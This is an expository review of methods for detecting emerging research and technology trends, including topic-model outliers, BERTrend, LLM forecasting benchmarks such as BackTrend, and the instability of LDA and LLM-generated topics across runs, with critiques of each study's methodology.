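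A weak signal is a trend that is barely visible at first and later becomes prominent. The business strategist Igor Ansoff introduced the idea in 1975. Because the definition depends on what happens later, nobody can be sure at the time which faint trends are weak signals. Some researchers have followed documents that don't yet belong to any topic, while others have started from mature topics and worked backward.

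### Articles that fit no topic

Analysts often discard BERTopic's outliers, the documents that fit no cluster, as noise. Zve, Icard and colleagues (2025), in *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*, tested whether outliers later join topics. They collected 102 French news articles, published between December 2018 and August 2024, about a dispute over a research centre that the energy company TotalEnergies planned on the campus of École Polytechnique, an engineering school. At each of 20 monthly steps, they clustered all the articles published by then. They counted an outlier as converted if it joined a topic at a later step. They ran the analysis with nine embedding models because each represents the articles differently.

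On average, 80% of outliers converted. The team then repeated the study on 312 American news articles about greenhouse gas emissions, published between January 2022 and August 2023, and the average was 81%. Results varied much more between models in English, from 41% with two models to 100% with five.

Many of the outliers counted in these rates would convert even if no new topic ever appeared. Suppose ten subjects each make up a tenth of the coverage throughout, and a cluster needs at least five articles. After 20 articles, each subject has about two, so all 20 are outliers. After 100 articles, each subject has about ten, and nearly all of the first 20 belong to a cluster, so the conversion rate is close to 100%.

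Something like this seems to have happened in the French study. In November 2020, eight of the nine models found no topics and classed all 48 articles published by then as outliers. As more articles about the same dispute arrived, clusters formed and took in 65% to 100% of those 48.

Outliers also joined topics when almost no articles had been added. Only two French articles arrived after September 2023, yet in the seven models that still had outliers, between 12.5% and 50% of the outliers later joined a topic. In one of these models, the number of outliers rose from 30 to 43, so at least 11 articles must have dropped out of topics. In the English study, the five models with perfect scores classed between 49 and 96 of 236 articles as outliers in June 2023, and all of those outliers had joined topics by July. Redrawn clusters are a more likely explanation than dozens of articles all proving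 to be early signs of new topics in the same month.

Zve and colleagues also measured whether the models agreed about which outliers converted, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. They found strong agreement, at 0.70 in French and 0.68 in English. But if nine models each converted 80% of outliers independently, the score would still be about 0.61. Shuffling the articles' dates and repeating the analysis would give a better comparison for the conversion rate. If 80% of outliers still converted, the rate would not depend on the order in which the news appeared.

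### Separating new topics from old ones

The 2025 study counted outliers that joined an existing topic together with those that joined a new one, although the first kind is not an early sign of a new topic. *From Noise to Signal* (Zve, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) introduced categories that separate the two. Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia (2026) then tried to predict, on the day an outlier was published, whether it would join a topic that did not yet exist (*Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*).

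The study used 1,616 French articles on hydrogen energy and 2,445 on climate change, all from spring 2025, and clustered them daily with eleven embedding models. Even when a single model's verdict was enough, only 44% of the hydrogen outliers and 45% of the climate outliers came before a new topic. When at least four models had to agree for hydrogen and six for climate, the shares were 25% and 17%. The corpora differ from those of 2025, but the drop from the original 80% suggests that much of that figure came from outliers joining existing topics.

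One successful prediction concerned an article from 25 April 2025 on storing hydrogen in German salt caverns. Two weeks later, a topic on underground hydrogen storage formed around it. In the strictest test, the program learned from earlier articles and made predictions for the following week.

| | Hydrogen | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers tested | 253 | 342 |
| Came before a new topic | 42 | 26 |
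| F1 of the program | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| F1 of always answering "yes" | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The program does far better than always answering "yes", but two choices make the task easier than a real forecast. Zve and colleagues left out articles that some models, but too few, flagged as the start of a new topic. Nobody could have known on the day of publication which articles these would be. The training labels also seem to come from the whole period, which would be a form of look-ahead bias. In that case, the training data for 1 May would already have labelled the salt cavern article a success, although its topic did not form until 9 May.

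Almost all of the program's accuracy came from an article's position among the vectors. Articles far from every existing topic were the most likely to come before a new one. This is partly built into the task, because such articles are unlikely to join an existing topic, so any topic they do join will probably be new.

The predicted chance of a new topic was lower when the corpus contained many outliers on the day an article was published. Outliers probably accumulate as the corpus grows, so their number may partly reflect how late the article was published. An article from the final week counts as a failure if no topic forms around it, even though there is little time left for one to form.

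A new topic can also consist of as few as five similar articles. Zve and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to judge whether the topics are new or important. Even a perfect forecast would predict only that a few more articles on the subject will follow within weeks.

### Noise, weak signals and strong signals

*BERTrend* (Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean, 2024) starts slightly later, when a very small topic already exists. The program, developed at the French electricity grid operator RTE, divides a corpus into short periods and runs BERTopic on each one, allowing clusters of just two documents. If a new topic closely resembles an earlier one, the program merges them. Otherwise, it tracks the new topic separately.

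Each topic has a popularity score, which begins as its number of documents and rises by one for every document added. If a period brings no new documents, the score shrinks:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot e^{-0.01\,d^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of days since the topic last received a document. With two-day periods, a topic that has 20 documents and receives no more falls to 19, 16, 11, 6 and then 2 after ten days. This may suit news, where topics change quickly. With the weekly periods that Boutaleb and colleagues used for research papers, the same formula would reduce a topic from 20 to 12 after one week without a paper and to below 2 after two weeks, though a two-week gap means little in research.

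The program then compares the score with those of all topics over a recent window, such as the past week or month.

| Popularity | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | Strong signal | Strong signal |
| Between the 10th percentile and the median | Weak signal | Noise |
| Below the 10th percentile | Noise | Noise |

Boutaleb and colleagues tried the program on 184,811 *New York Times* articles and 367,248 computer science abstracts. In January 2020, a topic on the new coronavirus appeared as a weak signal and became a strong one within days. When they gave the program a description to look for ("Diseases, Outbreaks, Illnesses, Viruses"), it found a relevant article from 6 January, 12 days earlier than without the description. The earlier detection is useful, but it depends on someone knowing what kind of event to watch for. Among the abstracts, the program classed attention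 models, a neural network technique, as a weak signal before June 2017. They became a strong signal after the transformer, a new design built around attention, appeared that month.

Boutaleb and colleagues chose both examples, which are famous successes, because they are easy to interpret. The program flagged 10 to 20 weak signals in every two-day period of the newspaper. The researchers don't count how many of them grew and how many faded, so nobody can calculate the program's precision. They concede that weak signals and noise behave very similarly, and that no agreed test for telling them apart existed.

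### Working backward from mature topics

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to provide such a test in *BackTrend*. They took 25 mature topics in artificial intelligence, such as large language models and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). For each topic, they looked for research directions that were faint in 2019 and grew until 2024. They then asked language models to name these precursors using only evidence from before 2024.

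Researchers collected about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. They used a language model to list the problems and methods in the abstracts up to 2023, and merging similar entries left 133,426 candidates. For each year, they calculated each candidate's share of the papers on its mature topic, excluding surveys because a single survey mentions many directions.

A candidate had to pass four tests. The main example is retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before answering a question. With its 2023 share set to 1.00, this candidate's share rose from 0.03 in 2019 to 0.17 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021 and 0.45 in 2022, and reached 2.95 in 2024.

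| Test | Requirement for a method | Retrieval-augmented language models |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | An exponential curve fitted to the shares up to 2023 must rise | Rises about 2.2-fold a year |
| Confirmation | The 2024 share must be at least 1.2 times the earlier peak | 2.95 times |
| Persistence | The share must not fall by more than 20% from one year to the next, except from a year with only one paper | Rises every year |
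| Faint start | Any share before growth began must be no higher than the share when growth began, or than 60% of the 2023 share | Growth began in 2019, so there is no earlier share to check |

For problems, the persistence test requires the 2023 share to be at least 80% of the highest share since growth began. None of the four tests limits how common a direction may be at the start, so its starting share only has to be small compared with its later share.

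The second test counts a paper up to 2023 if its abstract matches the candidate, but counts a 2024 paper if it cites any of the candidate's earlier papers. Zhou and colleagues changed the method because directions are often renamed as they mature. But papers also cite work outside their own subject. Suppose 1% of abstracts match a candidate in both 2023 and 2024, while 3% of the 2024 papers cite one of its early papers. The candidate would seem to triple without having grown. Part of the jump from 1.00 to 2.95 may therefore come from the change of method.

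The four tests left 125 candidates. Two AI researchers on the team reviewed them and kept 66, 34 problems and 32 methods. They removed one, transparent face masks, because it was a physical object, and the other 58 because their growth curves had the wrong shape.

### How the language models did

Of the seven systems, three were large language models working from memory, two received 50 relevant papers for each topic, and two were agents that could search the literature repeatedly. The team asked each system for at least ten problems and ten methods per topic. Another language model then judged whether each prediction named the same specific direction as one of the 66. Two people checked the predictions and arrived at similar scores.

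| System | Evidence | F1 | Precursors found in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Memory | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| DR-Tulu-8B | Own searches | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Memory | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Tongyi-DR-30B | Own searches | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Memory | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |

The F1 scores make the systems look worse than they are, because the highest possible score is far below 100%. The 66 precursors form 30 lists, one for problems and one for methods in each topic that has them, and 16 of these lists contain a single precursor. On such a list, a system that names the precursor along with nine other directions has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, for an F1 of 18%. If each precursor matches one prediction, a system that found all 66 with ten predictions per list would have an average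 F1 of about 33%. The last column is a better guide because it avoids this problem, but it shows that the best system found fewer than one precursor in five. Newer models have overtaken all of these systems, so the scores don't show what AI can do now.

More searching helped only up to a point. The Tongyi agent found 6.6% of the precursors without searching, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searches, and 10.4% with no limit on the number of rounds.

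Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's errors into four types. In topic drift, the model predicted a neighbouring problem. For trustworthy AI, the list included how well people's trust matches what a system can do, but GPT-5.4 predicted work on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Other predictions were at the wrong level of detail, such as small components of image networks where the list had whole families of designs. Predictions that the team call lexical near-misses used the right vocabulary for the wrong direction. Finally, GPT-5.4 often found only part of a list. For large language models, it named two of the five problems, ranked only tenth and eleventh.

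Some of these errors may be due to the list. Two people reviewed 100 unmatched predictions without seeing the list, and judged 57% and 49% of them to be plausible weak signals. GPT-5.4's second prediction for large language models, hallucination and factual unreliability, matched nothing on the list. "LLM factuality" had been one of the 125 candidates that passed all four tests, but the reviewers removed it because of its curve. They also removed code generation models and reasoning abilities in large language models, so a forecaster who named either in 2023 would have received no credit.

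### How close the benchmark comes to forecasting

The benchmark gives each system the name of the mature topic, but in 2019 most of the difficulty was in knowing that large language models would matter. A system that can name their precursors when given the topic might still fail to pick those precursors out from thousands of other topics.

It is also debatable whether the 25 topics are mature. The study treats them as mature outcomes, but they come from a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Weak signals in science and technologies 2024*, which presents its 221 entries as weak signals and technologies at an early stage of development. Some of the topics are also very small. Multimodal hate speech, which combines text and images, had between 3 and 29 papers a year from 2019 to 2023.

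Seven of the 25 topics have no precursors. In five, no candidate passed the four tests, and in the other two, the reviewers rejected every candidate that passed. Zhou and colleagues repeated the search with more papers and coarser groupings and still found none, so they conclude that some fields grow without a detectable early sign. They say a good system should decline to answer for these topics, and that none did. But they had asked every system for at least ten signals, so this shows little about whether the systems could recognise when a topic has no precursors.

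One of the empty topics shows how the boundaries of a corpus can make a method appear to decline. In research on self-supervised convolutional networks, a kind of image model trained without labels, contrastive pretraining grew from 1 paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023, or 11% of that year's papers. In 2024, only 7 of 664 papers cited early work on the method. Researchers had moved it to transformers, which were outside the topic, so a forecast based on its earlier growth would have been wrong within this corpus even though the method hadn't failed.

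The benchmark defines a signal by its later growth, so it can't show how often a direction that looks promising later grows. The team could estimate this from their own data by counting the candidates that passed the three tests available at the end of 2023 but failed the 2024 test.

Zhou and colleagues report that in the five topics where nothing passed the tests, about nine in ten candidates appeared in only one year before 2024. Between 0.5% and 6% of these single-year candidates rose in 2024, but nothing the researchers found in the earlier record distinguished the ones that rose from the rest. All 66 precursors on the list had appeared in at least two years, so the benchmark leaves out the earliest stage, when a forecast would be most valuable.

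Zhou and colleagues left topic models out of the comparison because, they explain, a topic model produces clusters and trend lines for a whole corpus, and turning these into a list of precursors for one topic would require extra steps with no standard form. But they could have tested a momentum baseline, which would rank each topic's candidates by growth up to 2023 and submit the top ten. This would need no language model, and they had already calculated the yearly shares of all 133,426 candidates. The baseline might well beat 18.5%, since the team chose the answers partly by their growth up to 2023.

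Look-ahead bias also affects the scores. The team removed papers published after 2023 from the search results, but could only instruct the models to ignore what they had learned in training, and the best system relied entirely on that training. Zhou and colleagues note that any leaked information would raise the scores, which makes the low results more convincing.

### Forecasting papers and combinations of ideas

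Two other studies predict more specific things about future research. Besides forecasts of topic shares, the *PreScience* benchmark tests whether a model can write the title and abstract of a future paper, given the earlier papers that most influenced it. Another language model then rates the similarity of the generated abstract to the real one from 1 to 10.

GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and a version that could search the earlier literature averaged 5.86. Submitting one of the influential papers unchanged would have scored 4.31, so GPT-5 improved on its input by only about 1.3 points. The list of influences contains much of the answer, as the name of a mature topic does. This test is cleaner than BackTrend in one respect, because GPT-5's training data end before the earliest paper it had to predict.

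Ajith and colleagues also had their models generate a year's worth of artificial papers, each of which could build on earlier artificial ones. These papers were less varied than real papers from the same period, and they increasingly resembled one another. A model that keeps producing similar ideas is likely to miss the unusual ones that researchers look for as weak signals.

In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), Gu and Krenn predict which pairs of existing ideas will attract citations once someone combines them. They listed 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics and used 21 million papers to find which pairs had already appeared together. Gu and Krenn trained a neural network on pairs that had not appeared together by 2016, using the citations that papers combining them had received by 2019. They then checked its predictions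 for pairs that had not appeared together by 2019 against citations up to 2022.

The network scored an AUC of 0.948 at predicting which concept pairs would reach 100 citations. It ranked a randomly chosen pair that reached 100 above a randomly chosen pair that didn't 94.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single input, a measure of how many neighbouring concepts the pair shared, scored 0.888 on its own.

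Most of this accuracy comes from predicting which pairs anyone will study. The average pair received 0.029 citations because researchers combined hardly any of them. When Gu and Krenn used only pairs that researchers later combined, and tested the network on separating those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, the AUC fell to about 0.67.

Precision can also be very low despite a high AUC when successes are rare. For pairs reaching ten citations, one setting of the network caught 83% of the successes and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. If 1,000 of 10 million pairs were successes, it would flag 830 of them and about a million failures. The top of the ranking is more useful, since the highest-ranked pairs received over 1,000 times as many citations as the average. For the years after January 2023, the network ranked "renewable energy" with "cancer cell" first among some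 694 million unconnected pairs, which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

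## Whether a trend survives a second run of the model

In the studies of outliers, many news articles changed topics only because the program had redrawn its clusters. Redrawn clusters can also affect any trend line from a topic model. If a second run on the same documents draws a topic's boundary in a different place, the topic's share may rise in one run and stay flat in the other. A rise is good evidence only if other reasonable runs show it too.

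### Repeating a topic model of British research

For Britain's national research evaluation in 2014, universities submitted case studies of how their research had benefited society. King's College London and the company Digital Science sorted the case studies into topics with LDA. In *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora*, Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018) set out to repeat this work with the 6,638 published case studies.

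They first invited Digital Science to take part, but the company replied that generating the same model again would be "practically impossible". King's had worked from text extracted from the original PDFs rather than the published versions, and the researcher responsible had left. The result could also depend on the software version and on the random seed, a number that determines a program's sequence of random draws.

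Hecking and Leydesdorff therefore fitted their own model and tested how easily its topics changed. They fixed the seed, fitted LDA to all the case studies, and then refitted it 20 times, leaving out 50 documents, then 100, and so on up to 1,000. They matched each new topic to the most similar original one and counted the top words that the two shared:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{TS}\sum_{i}\max_j |t_i \cap t_j|$$

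Here *T* is the number of topics, *S* is the number of top words per topic, and the bars denote the number of words that new topic *i* shares with original topic *j*. If a model has two topics with ten top words each, and their best matches share eight and five words, the similarity is 13/20, or 0.65.

For comparison, the words were also grouped with principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique that uses matrix algebra and no random draws. Leaving out 50 documents, less than 1% of the collection, changed the LDA topics considerably. For most numbers of topics, the worst PCA result was better than the best LDA result. Both methods became less stable as the number of topics rose.

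The results were more reassuring for a model with only eight topics. The top ten words varied between runs, but the classification stayed much the same, with a Cramér's V of about 0.7, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect match. Medicine, education and industry probably differ enough in vocabulary for almost any run to separate them. Hecking and Leydesdorff said this increased their trust in LDA's reliability. They still advised against basing decisions on it when the documents are only a sample, because small changes in the sample can greatly affect the results.

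The test may overstate how much the missing documents mattered. Leaving out 50 documents also works like choosing a new seed, because the same seed then assigns its random numbers to different words. This fits the results, in which LDA's similarity was already low after the first 50 documents were removed and then fell only slowly, while PCA's fell more clearly as more were removed. PCA's stability also has limited value here, since its eight factors explained only 3% of the variation in word use and its topics were less coherent than LDA's.

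*Co-word Maps and Topic Modeling* (2015), an earlier study that Leydesdorff co-wrote, compared a topic model with a map of words that occur together, using fewer than 1,000 documents. The two methods gave unrelated results from the same texts. In documents about research evaluation, the topic model put "peer" and "review" in different topics.

### Random starts, document order and missing words

LDA starts from random values, so two runs can produce different topics that fit the documents about equally well. Embedding-based models have a similar problem. According to *TriTopic* (2026), two runs of standard programs often have an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72. This index is 1 when both runs group the documents identically and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

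The order of the documents can affect the final topics because many programs update the topics as they work through the documents, even though LDA itself treats the documents as interchangeable. In *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?*, Agrawal, Fu and Menzies (2016) tested this on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They fitted 40 topics, shuffled the posts and fitted the model again. The table shows how many of each topic's top nine words appeared in the closest topic from the second run.

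| Words shared, out of nine | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 |

Only three of the 40 topics had the same nine words in the second run. Agrawal and colleagues write that 25 topics shared 55% of their words or fewer, but their table lists 21. The table also lists two topics twice with different scores, so the counts are approximate. Their procedure for repeated runs changes the random seed as well as the document order, so the instability probably comes from both.

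One remedy for unstable topics is LDADE, a program that searches for the LDA settings that give the most repeatable ones. It adjusts the number of topics, how evenly documents mix topics, and how evenly topics spread over words. It starts with ten random combinations of these settings and scores each by shuffling the documents, running LDA repeatedly and checking how often the same words reappear together. It then creates new combinations from old ones. For example, three combinations with 30, 50 and 40 topics might produce one with 30 + 0.7 × (50 − 40) = 37. LDADE keeps a new combination if it scores at least as well as the one it would replace, and it stops after three rounds.

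On Stack Overflow, LDADE, which searches for the best model settings, produced 27 topics. The typical topic shared seven of its nine words with its closest match in another run, up from five before tuning, and none shared fewer than five. The search made the analysis three to five times slower. The best settings differed between collections, so Agrawal and colleagues advise against copying them from an earlier study.

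Some of the improvement may come from having 27 topics instead of 40, since broad topics are easier to find again. But a new technology could disappear inside a broader topic, which would make the model less useful for tracking it. Repeatable topics can also be wrong, so *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) combines agreement between runs with a test on simulated documents whose true topics are known.

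*Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (2018) instead runs LDA many times, groups similar topics across runs and measures how stable each topic is. This suits trend tracking better because an analyst can keep the narrow topics and plot trends only for those that recur.

A topic can have the same top words in two runs of a model but a different trend line, because its share of each document can vary between runs. *Reliability of Topic Modeling* (2024) gives a constructed example in which the standard check shows perfect reliability across ten runs, even though the documents' topic shares differ.

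The choice of which words to remove matters most for new technologies, whose names are rare at first. The British case studies contained 30,934 different words, but only 898 occurred more than 100 times, and Hecking and Leydesdorff kept 890 of those for PCA. Suppose an analyst uses the same cut-off, and "perovskite" occurs 90 times in papers up to 2012 and 400 times in papers up to 2014. A model fitted in 2012 would leave out the word and assign the papers to topics by their other words. A model fitted in 2014 could include a perovskite topic whose trend line starts to rise before 2012.

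### When a topic splits in two

The number of topics can change a trend line even if nothing else differs. For example, an analyst who fits one model with 20 topics and another with 40 to the same papers could get different trend lines.

| Year | Batteries (20 topics) | Lithium-ion batteries (40 topics) | Solid-state batteries (40 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2019 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
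| 2020 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 2021 | 5.0% | 2.3% | 2.7% |

In the first model, the share of research on batteries grows by one percentage point a year. In the second, the closest topic is lithium-ion batteries, and its share hardly changes after 2019. An analyst who followed only that topic would conclude that battery research had stalled.

Adding the two lines together restores the growth, but real topics rarely split so neatly. Some of the papers may move to topics on chemistry or vehicles, and the analyst may not recognise that the second topic is about batteries. Neither model is wrong, but only the larger one shows that the recent growth came from solid-state batteries.

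Researchers have no agreed way to choose the number of topics. Lenz and Winker used a statistical criterion to choose 675 topics for German technology news. Digital Science told Hecking and Leydesdorff that the right number depends on the question, and that with too many topics the results become "incoherent nonsense". The narrow topics that could reveal a new technology are also the least likely to reappear in a second run.

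### Three measures of emergence on two technologies

A trend would be more convincing if quite different methods also found it. *Evaluating technological emergence using text analytics* (Ranaei, Suominen and colleagues, 2019) compared three methods on research abstracts published up to 2016, 65,222 about LEDs and 10,968 about flash memory.

The first method Ranaei and colleagues used was the emergence score, whose criteria came out of the FUSE programme. A term qualifies if it appears in at least seven papers over at least three years, in at least twice as many papers in the recent period as in the base period, and in the work of authors who don't all write together. The second method was the yearly change in each word's count. They calculated this both from plain counts and with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in a few documents and rare elsewhere. The third was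 the topic model LDA, with eight topics for LEDs and 15 for flash memory. They chose these numbers using a statistical measure and some trial and error.

Plain counts were of little use, because they picked out general words such as "memory" and "voltage". The emergence score and LDA both detected five technologies:

- **Flash memory:** phase-change memory and resistive memory, two possible successors to flash.
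- **LEDs:** phosphorescent organic LEDs, graphene, and visible light communication, which uses LEDs to transmit data.

The agreement on growth is weaker than this list suggests, because Ranaei and colleagues counted a technology as detected by LDA if it appeared in a topic, whether or not the topic was growing. Only two of the eight LED topics gained share, one on organic LEDs and one on the spectrum of the emitted light. Graphene and visible light communication appeared in topics that didn't gain share. For flash memory, Ranaei and colleagues highlight a graphene topic for its recent steady growth, but graphene isn't among the ten terms with the highest emergence scores.

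The leading words in the TF-IDF counts were mostly specific materials, and they changed almost completely from year to year. Ranaei and colleagues list no overlap between these words and the results of the other two methods. But "memristor", which they describe as a common synonym for resistive memory, had the largest increase of any word in the flash memory abstracts between 2009 and 2010. All three methods therefore picked up resistive memory in some form.

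Some of the disagreement comes from the number of topics. With eight topics for 65,222 abstracts, the average topic covers about 8,000, so papers on a promising new material would barely change a topic's trend line. Ranaei and colleagues conclude that LDA suits strategic overviews and TF-IDF suits detailed work, and they decline to rank the methods. They judged the results against a list of technologies they had drawn up from recent publications. The comparison therefore shows how well the methods describe known developments, but not whether any of them would have given an early warning.

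### Why quality scores don't settle the matter

When two runs disagree, an analyst might keep the one with the better quality score. Early studies scored a topic model by how well it predicted words in documents it had not been fitted to. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether models that scored well this way also produced topics that made sense to people. They fitted three kinds of model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics.

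In one study, people saw five leading words from a topic plus one that didn't belong, and tried to find the intruder. This is easy with "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", but hard if the topic has no clear theme. In one topic about politics, seven of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put that word in the topic. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted new text best, but people found its intruders least often. Models with more topics also tended to predict better while making less sense to people.

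Researchers then turned to coherence, the score based on words that occur together. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed better coherence. None had asked people to judge the topics, and only 11 reported repeated runs or significance tests.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 people per topic. One of the neural models clearly had the best automatic coherence score. People spotted intruder words more often in its topics than in LDA's, but they preferred LDA's topics when they rated them directly. Even the best automatic scores showed a significant difference about a fifth of the time when people's judgements showed none.

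Coherence scores can disagree with human judgement partly because they favour narrow topics with unusual words. A topic with "city", "mayor" and "state" scored only 0.09, although everyone found its intruder, the added word that didn't belong. A topic of naval terms such as "waterline" and "boilers" scored 0.33, but only 65% of people found its intruder. Hoyle and colleagues did not test BERTopic, so its large lead over LDA in coherence may be real. But that lead alone doesn't show that people would find its topics better.

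None of these scores measures whether a topic's share is right. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) borrows more useful standards from content analysis, in which people sort texts by hand. The same person should sort the texts the same way twice, and a second person should agree. For a trend line, an analyst could rerun the model with new seeds and then with other reasonable settings, draw the line each time, and report a rise only if most of the lines show it. Hecking and Leydesdorff compared topics between runs, as did Agrawal and colleagues, but neither team compared trend lines.

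### Pipelines that choose the model automatically

Some newer software uses coherence to choose the topic model automatically. *AutoCluster, AutoTopicModeling, AutoTrendAnalysis* (Abolfadl, Abla and colleagues, 2026) first divides a corpus into clusters of similar papers. In each cluster, it compares four topic models on a quarter of the papers, then compares the best two on half of the papers. The table shows how many clusters each model was chosen for.

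| Corpus | NMF | LDA | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (50,000 papers) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Software engineering (30,000 papers) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A machine learning conference (7,000 papers) | 6 | 0 | 2 |

NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation) splits the table of word counts into two smaller tables without negative numbers. The fourth model, latent semantic analysis, never performed best. Abolfadl and colleagues conclude that each cluster needs its own model. They may be right, but they report no repeated runs, so the best model for some clusters might change with a new random seed.

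Next, the software forecasts each topic's number of papers and labels the topic a strong signal, a weak signal or noise, using rules adapted from BERTrend. For the computer science papers, Abolfadl and colleagues made separate forecasts for the next week, month and year, and the label changed for 11 of the 24 topics. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on separate devices, was a strong signal in the weekly forecast, noise in the monthly one and a weak signal in the yearly one. Some changes are reasonable because the forecasts cover different periods, but a user who saw only one forecast would not know how much the label depended on the time step.

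*Forecasting Technological Directions in Wireless Networks and Mobile Computing via AutoML Framework* (Abolfadl, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar pipeline to 127,820 abstracts. Different models again performed best in different clusters. The pipeline produced 170 topic labels, which a DeepSeek language model merged into 49. Merging labels can hide a fast-growing subject, just as choosing fewer topics can. This version also counts a signal as strong above the 40th percentile, whereas the other version requires the 50th.

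### Topics written by language models

Language models can also read the documents and name the topics. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) explains that people usually have to judge these topics, because they have names instead of word lists and coherence scores don't apply to them.

Topics from language models can vary even more between runs. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the same 1,000 customer comments up to ten times for each of three questions, such as the top five reasons for giving feedback. They measured how much the themes changed between two runs as

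$$\text{churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs and *M* is the number that match. If each run lists five themes and only one matches, churn is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

| Method | Average churn |
|---|---|
| All comments at once | 0.765 |
| Ten batches, then a summary | 0.841 |
| Stored list of themes, with comments already labelled | 0.104 |

Asking for only the top few themes probably makes the results differ more between runs, since the fifth and sixth most common themes could easily swap places. But such near-ties are unlikely to explain why only about a quarter of the themes matched.

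With the stored list, the counts for matching themes were identical in every run, because the system looked up existing labels instead of sorting the comments again. Bagal and colleagues tested their own production system, and they stress that they measured consistency, not accuracy.

A stored list of topics would make trend lines more repeatable, but a new technology would not be on it. Someone would have to notice the technology and add it to the list, and its trend line would start on the day it was added unless they also relabeled the older documents.
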